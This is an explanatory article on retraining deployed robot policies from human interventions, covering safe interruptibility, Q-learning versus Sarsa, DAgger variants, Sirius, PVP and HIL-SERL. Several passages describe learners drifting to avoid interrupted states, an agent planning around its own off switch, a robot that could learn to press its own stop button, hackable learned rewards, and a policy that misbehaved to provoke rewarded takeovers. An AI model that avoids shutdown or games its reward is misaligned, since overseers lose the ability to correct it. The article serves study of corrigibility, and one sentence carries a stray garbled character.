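# Updating deployed reinforcement learning policies from human interventions

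## How a deployed policy is supervised and updated

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trying actions and receiving a numerical score, the reward. Training produces a policy, a rule that picks an action for each situation. Such policies now run on robots and vehicles, often supervised by a person who can stop the machine or take the controls. An intervention is any act by which the supervisor stops, blocks or replaces the policy's actions. Supervisors intervene primarily to prevent failures and accidents. Engineers also record interventions and use them to retrain the policy, but they disagree about how the learning algorithm should treat an intervention.

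### States, rewards and values

For example, a robot might carry boxes from warehouse shelves to a conveyor belt while an operator watches on camera, with a stop button and a joystick within reach. The state s describes the robot's situation at one moment, including where it is, what it is holding and where the forklifts are. The action a is the next command to its motors. The policy, written π(a | s), gives the probability of each action in each state. Each action leads to a new state s′ and a reward r, which is 1 when a box lands on the belt and 0 otherwise. The standard mathematical model, the Markov decision process, includes the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

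Because rewards can arrive long after the actions that earned them, the learner has to score whole courses of action. It uses the discounted return,

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …,

where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes a reward count for less the later it comes. The action-value function Q(s, a) is the return to expect from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. As Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, explain, a learner that has the Q function of the best possible policy needs nothing else: in each state it takes the action with the highest Q.

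Suppose γ is 0.9 and the robot stands at the end of an aisle with a box. The long route delivers the box on the fourth step, so its value is 0.9³, or about 0.73. A shortcut across the forklift lane delivers it on the second step, which is worth 0.9, but three times in ten the robot hits something and delivers nothing. The shortcut's value is therefore only 0.63, and the robot takes the long route. If collisions happened only one time in ten, the shortcut would be worth 0.81 and the robot would take it, because the reward includes no penalty for damaging a forklift or injuring a driver.

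### Learning from someone else's actions

To estimate Q, the learner uses transitions, each a record (s, a, r, s′) of a single step. It moves its estimate of Q(s, a) toward r plus γ times the estimated value of s′. On-policy methods learn only from transitions that the current policy has just produced. Off-policy methods train one policy, the target policy, on transitions produced by another, the behaviour policy. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, off-policy methods can need far less new data because they can draw on several sources. But if the target policy favours an action that nobody has tried in that state, the data contain no record of what would follow.

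Takeover data are off-policy because a person chose the actions. Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2023), in *Robot Learning on the Job*, write the joint behaviour of operator and robot as a single policy,

π(a | s) = I(s) · πᴴ(a | s) + (1 − I(s)) · πᴿ(a | s),

where πᴴ is the human's way of acting, πᴿ is the robot's policy, and I(s) is 1 when the person has control and 0 otherwise. The log records the behaviour of the mixture, while the aim is to improve πᴿ alone.

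Mixing human and robot steps can mislead a learner. If a robot turns into the forklift lane and the operator takes over, backs it out and delivers the box, an algorithm that adds up rewards over many steps will credit the turn with the operator's success. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning While Deploying*, may have seen this effect in a fleet of 16 two-armed robots. For long tasks, they summed rewards over ten chunks of motor commands when training on stored data, but switched to one chunk once live data came in because they found long sums less effective. They suggest the mixing of human and robot steps as a possible reason. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, warn operators that long takeovers ending in success make the learner overestimate values, especially early on, and can destabilise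 training.

### The deployment loop

The loop starts from a prior policy, the policy as deployed, before any update from interventions. Liu and colleagues train a network to copy a small number of human demonstrations. Wang and colleagues start from a vision-language-action model, a large network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs motor commands. They first train it further on stored data from expert demonstrations, attempts by older policies, and sessions in which people deliberately explored the ways the robot could fail.

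The robot then uses the prior policy to fetch boxes in the warehouse while the operator watches. Most of the time, the operator does not intervene. When the operator judges that the robot has made a mistake or is about to, they intervene, and later give control back or reset the robot.

The system logs every transition and must record whether the human or the policy acted. Liu and colleagues label each step as a demonstration, a robot action or a human intervention. They then relabel the last 15 robot actions before each intervention, about two seconds' worth, as "pre-intervention", reasoning that the operator reacted to something in that stretch. Wang and colleagues store takeover segments with all the other data, replacing the policy's actions with the human's, and give reward only if the whole attempt succeeds. Luo and colleagues use two stores. Human corrections go into both, while the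 policy's own steps go into only one. Each training batch draws equally from the two stores, so rare corrections have more weight in training than their share of the robot's working time.

The updated policy then replaces the old one on the robot. How often this happens varies widely. Liu and colleagues work in rounds, keeping the previous policy in use while the next one trains. In the 16-robot fleet, a central computer sends out new weights every 50 training steps. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, collect a batch of attempts, retrain, and repeat if necessary, though one pass was often enough. They start each retraining from the original pre-trained network instead of the latest version, which helped to avoid drift over several rounds.

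Liu and colleagues expected operators to adjust when they choose to intervene as the robot's behaviour changes, so a fall in interventions could come from a better policy or a more relaxed operator. In their experiments, the share of steps controlled by a human fell from round to round. The policies' success rates when running alone also rose, which supports the first explanation, although only one operator took part in each task.

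### Why training does not end at deployment

After a robot is deployed in a warehouse, someone may move a rack, a supplier may switch to shinier tape, or a new forklift route may open. Wang and colleagues note more generally that deployed robots encounter objects, layouts and rare failures that no fixed training set covers.

The reward is also hard to specify, because nobody can easily write a formula for everything that matters in a warehouse. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) assumes that the true reward is unknown and that the learner has only a supervisor who recognises bad behaviour. Systems on real robots mostly use a crude substitute. Luo and colleagues train a classifier for each task, typically on 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure, and the robot gets a reward when the classifier labels the task as finished. Like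 the warehouse reward in the shortcut example, this reward ignores what happens along the way.

Reinforcement learning proceeds by trial and error, and on a physical machine some errors break things or hurt people. A supervisor can interrupt trials that risk damage or injury and let those with minor errors continue.

The results so far are good, but they do not isolate what interventions contribute. Amin and colleagues combined corrections with the robot's own attempts and more than doubled the rate of completed tasks on some of their hardest jobs; one policy made espresso for 13 hours straight. Wang and colleagues reached an average score of 0.91 with live updates and 0.79 without them on four tasks of three to five minutes each, such as brewing tea. Both groups also trained on the robots' unassisted successes and failures. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a fleet of 96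 robots that does without corrections. Operators only label outcomes and reset the scene, so every action used in further training comes from the robots.

Amin and colleagues acknowledge that taking over disrupts the task, that even experts' corrections vary in quality, and that corrections do little for subtle aspects of performance such as speed. They rely on corrections mainly to fix large mistakes and to get the robot past points where it would not find a way on its own.

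### What each kind of intervention leaves in the log

Suppose the robot again starts to turn into the forklift lane at the end of the aisle, and the operator presses the emergency stop button. This halts the policy and ends the log. Pronovost and colleagues give the stopped step a reward of −1 and every other step a reward of 0. This record shows that something was wrong at or before the stopped step, but not whether the robot should have waited, reversed or gone the long way round.

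Blocking an action is a narrower intervention, in which the supervisor, or a filter acting for the supervisor, refuses one command before it reaches the motors. The robot holds still or does something harmless, and the policy continues. *Human-in-the-Loop Methods for Data-Driven and Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Goecks, 2020) lists preventing catastrophic actions, along with demonstrating the task and judging performance, among the things people can do for a learner after very little data. The log should hold the state, the refused action and the substitute. The refused action has no next state because it never ran. If the software records it with the substitute's outcome, the data will wrongly show, for example, that the robot drove into a forklift lane without harm.

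During a takeover, the operator acts in place of the policy, and the log records each state with the operator's action. These records show one way to recover from a situation the policy actually reached, which demonstrations collected beforehand may never cover. They also show when the operator stepped in. A learning algorithm can use the actions and the timing separately. *Res-HIL* (2026), a method for training robots in dexterous manipulation, uses the timing of interventions to shape the reward and uses the human actions as direct examples for the part of the policy that is still learning.

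The long periods when the operator does not intervene also provide training data. *Learning from Interventions* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2020) treats both intervening and not intervening as feedback on the robot's actions. With this feedback, the system learned collision avoidance from scratch in a driving task, using a few hundred samples (about one minute) of expert control. How informative it is that the operator did not intervene depends on whether they were paying attention, which the log does not record.

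### Intervention strategies and decision rights

Pronovost and colleagues describe any supervisor by an intervention strategy, φ(s, a), which is the probability that the supervisor intervenes when the policy takes action a in state s. An operator who stops the robot eight times out of ten when it turns into the forklift lane has φ = 0.8 for that state and action. With a reward of −1 for each intervention and 0 otherwise, the average logged reward there is −0.8. A perfectionist might have φ = 1 for every action that differs from the best one, while another supervisor might have φ = 0 everywhere except at the forklift lane.

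The function φ is a simplification. People react late, so the chance of a stop depends on what the robot did a second ago as well as what it is doing now. Pronovost and colleagues had to simulate such delays separately. No one observes φ directly, because the learner receives only individual stops, and φ leaves out the reasons for them.

It also leaves out who has the authority to make four separate decisions: when to start an intervention, which replacement action to take, when to end the intervention, and how it enters training. The warehouse operator makes the first three, but whoever wrote the training software usually makes the fourth. Amin and colleagues, for instance, mark every human correction as a good action, which they call reasonable on the assumption that experts always correct well. An operator who fumbled a takeover could not stop it from being marked as good.

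The other rights can also be transferred or shared. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to judge robot behaviour, distinguishes human-gated systems, in which the person decides when to intervene, from robot-gated (more broadly, agent-gated) ones, in which a learned monitor requests help. In both, the person still supplies the correction, but this role can be shared too. In *RoboPrompt* (2026), the person gives only sparse input, and a small model turns it into a draft of the movement. The robot first gives priority to the person's intention, then shifts back toward what its own policy would do.

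Suppose an operator stops a robot at a forklift lane, steers it back into the aisle, and sends the log to the learner. There are four views of how the learner should use the intervention. The first is that it should disregard the intervention and learn the policy it would have learned without it. The second is that it should imitate the steering. The third is that it should treat the stop as a penalty and look for behaviour that avoids it. The fourth is that it should treat the stop as a move in a game by a supervisor who has private information, where the robot can also make moves, such as asking before it acts. The views differ on whether an intervention carries information about the task and, if so, whether that information lies in the replacement action, the stop itself, or what the supervisor knew at the time.

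## The view that learning should ignore interventions

The argument for ignoring interventions is that they are not part of the task the robot is learning. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that can either stay inside and sort boxes or go outside and carry boxes in. Carrying is more important, so it earns a reward of 1, while sorting earns 0.6. But it rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so the robot earns nothing for the trip. A trip outside is therefore worth 0.5 on average, less than the 0.6 for sorting, and the robot learns to stay inside.

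The owner still wants boxes carried in, and the shutdowns were only meant to protect the machine. The learner has treated the person as a fixed feature of the warehouse and solved a different task from the one the owner set. A rover tested on Earth has the same problem if staff stop it whenever it leaves the test yard. It should not learn to avoid the boundary, because there will be no staff or yard on Mars.

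### Interruptions as a temporary change of policy

Deleting every interrupted episode from the log creates a bias of its own. *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias* gives an example in which a learner chooses between action b, which leads to a state worth 1/2, and action a, which leads to a state worth 1/3 on average. One branch after a is worth 2/3 and the other is worth less. If the operator always interrupts on the poorer branch and the engineers delete those episodes, the data after a contain only the better branch. Action a then appears to be worth 2/3, so the learner switches to it and is interrupted more often than before.

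Orseau and Armstrong keep the data and change the policy instead. During an interruption the robot follows a substitute policy, and the learner treats the resulting actions as if the robot had chosen them. Their interruption scheme has three parts. The initiation function I gives a number between 0 and 1 for whether an interruption should start, based on what has happened so far, such as a signal from the operator's remote control. The bound θₜ, also between 0 and 1, limits how often the robot obeys at time t. The interruption policy πᴵᴺᵀ picks the actions during the interruption, for example by halting all motion. If I depends only on the current state s, the policy that actually runs is the mixture

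INTθ(π)(a | s) = θₜ I(s) · πᴵᴺᵀ(a | s) + (1 − θₜ I(s)) · π(a | s),

where π, the base policy, is what the robot would do if left alone. With θₜ at 1 and the operator's own steering as πᴵᴺᵀ, this is the formula given earlier for takeovers. Unlike the intervention strategy φ(s, a), I(s) does not depend on the action the robot is about to take. The scheme therefore suits an operator who reacts to where the robot is better than one who vetoes individual commands.

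### The definition of safe interruptibility

A learner is safely interruptible if interruptions during learning do not bias the policy it finally learns. MIRI, a research institute Armstrong was affiliated with, describes the aim as a policy that acts as if it will never be interrupted again, no matter how often it has been interrupted before.

The formal version compares two policies from the situations that the interrupted robot actually reaches. Let hₜ be the history up to time t under INTθ(π), and let V(π, hₜ) be the expected discounted return from following π without interruptions from then on. Let π* be the best policy when there are no interruptions. The base policy π is safely interruptible if, for every initiation function and every interruption policy, some sequence θₜ that rises to 1 gives

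V(π*, hₜ) − V(π, hₜ) → 0 as t → ∞

with probability 1. A weaker version requires only that the average gap over time shrink to zero.

A policy that has already reached π* and stopped learning trivially meets the requirement that learning ignore interventions. In the grid world of *Enter the Matrix* (Riedl and Harrison, 2017), a simulated robot trained without interruptions earned 9,967 points per trial. When a simulated human began pressing the stop button after training, the robot's score fell to 5,655, but it did nothing to prevent the presses. The requirement is harder to meet when a policy keeps learning under supervision, as it does in the deployment loop.

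### A counterexample with two states

Orseau and Armstrong use a small example to show that a policy can earn the most reward possible under interruptions and still fail their definition. The discount factor γ is 0.5. In state s₁, the robot can take action a, which earns 1 and leads to s₂, or action b, which earns 0.9 and leaves it in s₁. In s₂, a earns 1 and b earns 0. Interruptions happen only in s₂, where they force the robot to take b with probability θ.

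Without interruptions, the best policy always takes a and is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2. With interruptions, the second reward drops from 1 to 1 − θ on average. Even if every later reward were still 1, the policy would be worth at most

1 + 0.5(1 − θ) + 0.25 + 0.125 + … = 2 − θ/2

from s₁. That is 1.75 when θ is 0.5, and less as θ rises. Always taking b in s₁ is worth 0.9 / (1 − 0.5) = 1.8. Once θ reaches 0.5, a learner that maximises reward under interruptions therefore stays in s₁ for good.

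The robot never enters s₂ again, so the interruptions stop. A supervisor who judged it by its intervention count would find no fault. But its policy is permanently worth 0.2 less than the best one, even when no supervisor is present.

### Why Q-learning passes and Sarsa fails

Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard algorithms that keep a table of Q values and adjust one entry after each step. Both move Q(s, a) a fraction α of the way toward a target:

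Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α · target.

The target in Q-learning is r + γ maxₓ Q(s′, x), which uses the best action x available in the next state. The target in Sarsa is r + γ Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the robot actually takes next.

Suppose Q-learning and Sarsa both start with the correct values for the two-state example without interruptions, and θ is 0.5. In s₂, a is worth 2 and b is worth 1. The robot takes a in s₁, earns 1 and arrives in s₂. The Q-learning target is 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, whether or not an interruption follows. The Sarsa target is 2 if the robot then takes a, but 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 if an interruption forces b, for an average of 1.75. The target for taking b in s₁ is 0.9 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.9. Sarsa therefore begins to favour b in s₁ and ends up with the policy that avoids s₂.

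The bound θ does not appear in the Q-learning target. Interruptions change how often the robot visits each state, but not what it learns from a given step. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible if there are finitely many states, the robot can get from any state to any other, rewards are bounded, the learning rates shrink suitably, and the robot keeps trying every action in every state. Sarsa has to be modified slightly, so that it computes the target with an a′ drawn from the robot's own uninterrupted policy, even if the operator has forced a different action. Its Q values then converge to the same numbers whatever θ is.

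The property also depends on accurate logging. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) tested Rainbow, a deep-learning relative of Q-learning, in a small simulated warehouse with an interruption tile. Rainbow ignored the interruptions, as the theory predicts, but only after the researchers changed their code to update on the executed action instead of the one the agent had proposed.

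Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether policy-search methods, which adjust the policy directly, can be repaired as easily. They prove the weaker version of safe interruptibility for an idealised agent that learns to act well in every deterministic, computable environment but could not run on any real computer. They offer this as a counterexample to the concern that a superintelligent agent would resist being shut down. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Interruptibility*, thinks the approach covers much less. He考 argues that it changes what an agent learns after an actual interruption, so it does not help with an agent that includes its own off switch in its plans and realises that being switched off would keep it from its goals. The proof does not address such an agent, because it makes interruptions part of the agent's policy and not of the environment it plans for.

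### Why the stop button must sometimes fail

When the bound θ is 0.9, the robot is designed to ignore one in ten of the operator's button presses. A robot that always obeyed might never try its own actions in the states where operators interrupt, and Q-learning would have no data on them. At the edge of the forklift lane, for example, an interruption has to fail before a robot whose learning ignores interruptions can find out what happens if it drives on. If the danger is real, it will learn partly from collisions.

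The definition therefore lets θ start low and requires it to approach 1. One schedule that satisfies the theorem is θ = 1 − c/√n, where n counts visits to the state and c is a constant between 0 and 1. With c = 1, a press has a one in ten chance of failing at the hundredth visit and a one in a hundred chance at the ten-thousandth. Another schedule is θ = 1 − c/log t, where t is the total number of steps. With c = 1, about 7% of presses would still fail after a million steps. A smaller c makes failures rarer but slows exploration. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, note that such slow schedules guard against an operator who tries to interrupt at every step, and that θ could rise faster in practice. It would still be hard to justify using an emergency stop around people if it were designed to fail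 some of the time.

Riedl and Harrison object that engineers have to find a workable schedule by trial and error, and propose a method that doesn't need one. Their button switches the learner's sensors and motor commands to a simulated copy of the workplace, where it keeps working and earning reward while the operator moves the real robot to safety. Afterwards, a frozen copy of the policy drives the real robot back to work. Learning continues in the simulation until the real robot reaches a state with the highest reward it has ever received, so the lost time never lowers the Q values. The simulation has to match reality closely, because the robot could learn to press its own button if the task were easier in simulation.

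### Several learners at once

El Mhamdi and colleagues show that interrupting one learner can bias another that is never interrupted. In their example, two self-driving cars follow each other on a narrow road, with Adam in the front car and Bob in the rear one. Both cars earn reward for speed and lose some for driving too close to the car ahead. Adam often takes over to brake, which slows both cars, but he is afraid to brake when Bob's car is close behind. Bob's car therefore learns to tailgate, since the penalty for closeness is smaller than the reward it would lose to delays. If Adam later needs to brake for snow, he cannot do so safely because Bob's car is too close.

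The original definition does not carry over to this setting, because the best policy for one car depends on what the other car does. El Mhamdi and colleagues replace it with *dynamic safe interruptibility*. Under this definition, every agent must keep trying every action in every state even as θ approaches 1, and the next update must not depend on θ, given the current Q values, state and action.

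Q-learning meets both conditions if each agent sees what all the others did and learns values for combinations of actions, but not if each agent tracks only its own actions. The proof uses a game in which two agents each choose 0 or 1 and earn a reward of 1 if they match. Suppose interruptions force the second agent to choose 1, which is also its current preference. The first agent then earns a reward for choosing 0 only when the second is not interrupted and chooses 0 while exploring, which has probability (1 − θ)ε/2, where ε is the exploration rate. The first agent's estimate of the value of choosing 0 therefore depends on how often the second agent is interrupted.

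The fix is to tell every agent whenever any agent is interrupted, and to drop that step from training. This avoids the bias that comes from deleting whole episodes, because whether a step is dropped does not depend on its outcome. The proofs cover only Q values stored in tables. El Mhamdi and colleagues warn that a neural network might overfit to the states that interruptions push agents into, and they do not resolve that case.

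### When the reward is wrong

The main objection to ignoring interventions is that the robot can learn the very behavior the operator keeps stopping. In the earlier shortcut example, the robot cut across the forklift lane if collisions were rare enough, because its reward left out damage and injury. If an operator stops the robot whenever it turns into the lane, a safely interruptible learner will still settle on the shortcut, and will drive into the lane once the operator goes home. This counts as success under the definition. But if the true reward is unknown, as Pronovost and colleagues assume, each stop is evidence about what the robot should be doing.

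Orseau and Armstrong explicitly assume that the reward function is correct. If the robot prefers a dangerous shortcut, the engineers should correct the reward, and the robot will then avoid the shortcut with or without an operator. It makes sense to keep correcting the reward separate from stopping the robot, because a shutdown for rain can look the same in a log as a stop for a near miss. A learner that tries to avoid both will learn to avoid bad weather as well as bad driving.

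Whether this reply works depends on why operators intervene. Riedl and Harrison list several reasons, including exploration, a policy that is not yet good enough, faulty sensors and a wrong or incomplete objective. Further training can fix a poor policy if the reward is correct, but it makes the robot better at the wrong task if the objective is wrong.

The assumption of a correct reward is usually too strong for deployed robots. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), most practical reward functions are "hackable" to some degree, meaning that optimising them can lower the reward people care about. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) tested 22 vision-language models as automatic judges of 2,831 robot episodes, and none did well across all tasks. A model they trained for the purpose gave better results on real robots than a leading general model,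 but worse results than human-provided rewards.

Errors in a reward can also be hard to notice. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a robot in simulation to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using a learned model to score videos of its attempts. On a physical robot, the success rate rose from 10.8% to 17.5%, but the rate of opening the wrong drawer rose from 8.3% to 24.2%. Policies trained on the simulator's exact record of whether the task was complete succeeded 20.0% of the time and opened the wrong drawer 10.0% of the time. Nobody intervened in these trials, but if an operator had stopped the robot at the wrong drawer during training, the stops would have supplied information that the learned reward lacked. A safely interruptible learner would have ignored that information.

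Ignoring interventions is more reasonable when a reliable test covers everything that matters about the task, as a simulator's records sometimes can. It also makes sense when something unrelated to the robot's behaviour causes the interventions, such as rain, maintenance or the end of a shift. A real deployment will have both these interventions and ones caused by the robot's behaviour, so engineers who wanted to ignore only the unrelated ones would need operators to record why they intervened.

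Even with a correct reward, a policy may need to account for interruptions while it is running. The Q-learning theorem assumes that the current state contains everything the policy needs, but many policies also rely on a memory of recent events. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (Conrad, Panda and colleagues, 2026) studied simulated drones with such a memory. During an override, the memory kept updating on manoeuvres the policy had not chosen, and collisions became more likely after the policy regained control. The researchers redesigned the policy to take in information about the interruption, and their best version had 74% fewer collisions after interruptions than the standard policy. It flew just as well when there were no interruptions.

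## The view that the supervisor's corrections should be imitated

A learner that ignores interventions also discards what the operator does after taking the controls. On the second view of interventions, the learner should copy these actions because they are the valuable part. In its pure form, this approach requires no reward function, only a person who can do the task.

### Why copying demonstrations fails

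The simplest way to copy a person is behaviour cloning. Engineers record someone doing the task and train the policy to choose the recorded action in each recorded state. In their survey of robot learning, *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026) explain why small errors compound. If a gripper drifts slightly off an object, it may reach a state that no demonstration covers, where the policy has not learned a good action, so it drifts further.

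Suppose a robot has a 1% chance at each step of leaving the states it knows, and can't return once it has left. Over a task of 100 steps, it will spend an average of about 37 steps outside those states. If it could recover immediately after each slip, the average would be only one. Without recovery, and while slips remain rare, the expected number of lost steps grows with the square of the task's length, so doubling the length makes that number about four times larger.

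More demonstrations of the same kind may not help much, because experts seldom make mistakes and so seldom show how to recover from them. In *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025) trained a policy on 30,000 steps of human driving in a simulator. The recorded drives reached their destination 97% of the time, but the policy did so 7% of the time on new roads.

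### DAgger and HG-DAgger

In 2011 Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell proposed DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", which collects expert actions in the states that the learner reaches. Engineers train a policy on demonstrations and then run it. An expert gives the right action for each state the policy visits, including those that follow its mistakes. The engineers add these state-action pairs to the data, retrain on everything and repeat. After a few rounds the data cover the states the policy tends to drift into.

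The original scheme switches control between the policy and the expert at random, which Peng and colleagues consider unrealistic with a real person. A driver who gets the wheel only for a moment cannot steer normally, and the car may crash while the policy has control.

In HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger), which Michael Kelly and colleagues published in 2019, a person watches the policy drive, takes over when they think it necessary, and gives control back when the car is safe. Only the steps under human control go into the training data. These steps still start from the policy's own mistakes, but the person now acts continuously and can prevent accidents.

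HG-DAgger's data depend on when the person chooses to step in. Later methods such as MILE model that choice, and some systems train a second program to make it. HG-DAgger also discards everything the policy does on its own, including long stretches that the person watched and accepted. Two methods from 2020 use some of this discarded data. Spencer and colleagues treat the accepted stretches as feedback, as described earlier. Intervention Weighted Regression (IWR), by Ajay Mandlekar and colleagues, trains on both the robot's and the human's steps but gives the human's more weight.

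### Weighting the steps around a takeover

IWR still copies the actions that made a takeover necessary, because it treats all the robot's steps alike. The system that Liu and colleagues built, called Sirius, separates them by using the "pre-intervention" label described earlier. Each class of steps c gets the weight

w(c) = P*(c) / P(c),

where P(c) is the share of class c in the data and P*(c) is the share it should have in training. Interventions get half of the training weight and pre-intervention steps get none. Demonstrations keep their original share, and ordinary robot actions get whatever remains.

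Suppose the log is 20% demonstrations, 10% interventions, 5% pre-intervention steps and 65% ordinary robot actions. The weights are 1 for a demonstration, 0.5/0.1 = 5 for an intervention, 0 for a pre-intervention step and 0.3/0.65, or about 0.46, for an ordinary robot action. An intervention therefore counts almost eleven times as much as an ordinary robot action.

Liu and colleagues tested Sirius on two simulated assembly tasks and on a real arm that inserted gears and packed coffee pods. Each of the three rounds lasted until the operator had contributed a third as many steps as the initial demonstrations contained. In total, the operator steered about as much as in the demonstrations, and also had to watch the robot constantly. Sirius improved on the success rates of the best earlier methods by 8% in simulation and 27% on the real arm. Interventions also fell further than with IWR. The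 real-arm results come from a single training run per method, with 32 trials each.

Two further experiments support the idea that corrections are the most informative part of the log. Success peaked when interventions made up half of the training weight. Liu and colleagues also capped the memory at 500 attempts and deleted those with the fewest interventions first. On one task this left 15% of the data, yet the policy did at least as well as one trained on all the data and learned twice as fast. One explanation they offer is that attempts with many interventions also cover more varied situations, so the gain may not come from the corrections alone.

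### Proxy value propagation

A weight of zero stops the policy from copying a bad action but gives it no reason to avoid that action. Peng and colleagues address this with proxy value propagation, or PVP. During a takeover, their software records both the human's action aʰ and the action aⁿ that the policy would have taken. It then trains the Q function to give the human's action a value of +1 and the overridden one a value of −1, by minimising

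(Q(s, aʰ) − 1)² + (Q(s, aⁿ) + 1)².

These values replace the missing reward. The Q-learning update, with its reward term removed, spreads them to other steps by moving Q(s, a) toward γ maxₓ Q(s′, x). If γ is 0.9, an action that leads to a state where the person showed what to do gets a value of about 0.9, and the action before that gets about 0.81. The policy picks the action with the highest value, so it also learns from stretches in which nobody intervened.

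An overridden action never runs, so the log has no next state from which to compute its value. The seemingly simpler scheme of giving human actions a reward of +1 and overridden actions a reward of −1 can therefore use only the +1. When Peng and colleagues tried this, the policy learned to misbehave all the time, because every takeover earned a reward.

PVP's developers compared it with earlier methods in two driving simulators, MetaDrive and CARLA, with real people at the controls. HACO is an earlier method by three of the same researchers.

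| Method | Human-controlled steps in MetaDrive | Success in MetaDrive | Success in CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 30,000 | 7.3% | 20% |
| HG-DAgger | 39,000 | 4.5% | 47% |
| IWR | 35,800 | 46.5% | 60% |
| HACO | 19,200 | 13.9% | 40% |
| PVP | 14,600 | 85.7% | 73% |

The best ordinary reinforcement learning method reached an 82% success rate in MetaDrive, but it needed a million steps and crashed about 2,760 times, compared with 40,000 steps and about 77 crashes for PVP. When Peng and colleagues switched off the spread of values between steps, PVP's success rate fell to 22%, which suggests that copying corrections one step at a time would not have been enough. The comparison with other human-in-the-loop methods is less certain than it looks in the table, because they repeated those runs less often to save human time and reported the best version of the policy from each run.

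People can train a policy this way quickly. A session in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V* took 16 minutes, with about 1,200 human-controlled steps out of 20,000. *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (Peng, Liu and Zhou, 2025) applied the method to a four-legged robot and a wheeled delivery robot, adding a behaviour cloning term that keeps the policy close to the human's actions. Within 15 minutes and without prior training, the robots learned either to move forward while avoiding collisions or to follow a person at a distance.

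### A bound on violations during training

Peng and colleagues also prove a limit on how often the human and the policy together do something the human does not want. Three quantities determine it:

- ε is the largest probability that the human's own action is a bad one.
- κ is the largest probability that the policy chooses a bad action and the human fails to intervene.
- ψ is the intervention rate, the share of steps on which the human has control.

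If S is the expected number of bad actions, discounted by γ per step like a return, then

S ≤ (κ + εψ) / (1 − γ).

A bad action can happen on any step in two ways. Either the policy chooses it and the human lets it pass, which has probability at most κ, or the human is in control and makes a mistake, which has probability at most εψ. Adding κ + εψ over all future steps, with each step counting γ times as much as the one before, gives the factor of 1/(1 − γ).

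With γ = 0.99, κ = 0.01, ε = 0.02 and ψ = 0.3, the bound is (0.01 + 0.006)/0.01 = 1.6. Missed interventions account for 1.0 of this and the human's own errors for 0.6. If the policy improves until the human controls only 5% of steps, the bound falls to 1.1. It cannot fall below 1.0 unless κ also falls, so once takeovers become rare, the bound depends almost entirely on how often the supervisor misses a needed intervention.

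The bound is weaker in practice than it looks. It applies only while the human and policy work together, and does not limit what the policy does after the human leaves. κ depends on the policy as well as the person, because a policy that makes mistakes people tend to overlook will have a higher κ. The product εψ is valid only if ε applies to the states where people take over. These are often the hardest states, where a driver with a low overall error rate may do much worse.

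### Adding a reward

A policy that only imitates will, at best, perform as well as the people it copies. Several systems therefore combine takeovers with reinforcement learning. In HIL-SERL, the 2024 system by Luo, Xu and colleagues, the off-policy learner scores a human correction by its results, like any other transition. The policy shifts toward the operator's movement if that movement leads to success sooner than the robot's own, but a fumbled correction keeps a low value, so the policy can continue choosing other actions.

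The corrections mostly help the robot find good actions. HIL-SERL gives a reward only when the task is finished, so a robot that never finishes would have nothing to learn from. A takeover can lead it to its first success.

Amin and colleagues apply a similar combination to a large vision-language-action model, π*0.6. They train a value function to predict how many steps remain until the task succeeds. An action's advantage is how much better things went after it than the value function predicted. Actions are labeled "positive" if their advantage exceeds a threshold and "negative" otherwise, except that human corrections are always labeled "positive". The model learns to produce the kind of action that matches the label it is given, and in use it is always given the "positive" label.

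The tasks were folding laundry, making espresso and assembling cardboard boxes. The final policies succeeded more than 90% of the time on every task except folding a varied set of laundry, and on the hardest tasks they failed about half as often as the same model trained on demonstrations alone. For box assembly, each of two rounds used 600 unassisted attempts and 360 with an expert ready to intervene. With a ten-minute limit per attempt, the supervised attempts took at most 60 hours per round. Boxes finished per hour fell after the first round, then rose to twice the original rate after the second.

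In other experiments by Amin and colleagues, the robot learned without corrections. A policy for folding T-shirts and shorts was trained only on its own attempts, 300 per round. Its success rate passed 90% after one round, and it worked 50% faster after two. In a stricter test, a shirt counted as folded only if the collar was centred and faced up. After two rounds of 600 attempts, again without corrections, the policy succeeded 97% of the time. Reinforcement learning was therefore enough on these tasks, but nobody measured how much corrections contributed to box assembly. Corrections may matter more when the starting policy rarely succeeds. *EXPO-FT* (2026), which presents another method for training large robot policies, describes operators intervening often at first, then less and eventually not at all as the robot learned the task.

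### Who gets credit for a rescue

When takeovers are combined with rewards, the robot's mistake can get credit for the operator's rescue, as in the earlier forklift example. Pure imitation does not have this problem. Learning one step at a time reduces the error but doesn't remove it. The state where the operator took over gets a high value because deliveries tend to follow from it, and some of that value passes to the action that led there. Until the policy can perform the rescue itself, that value is too high because it depends on an operator who will not be there later.

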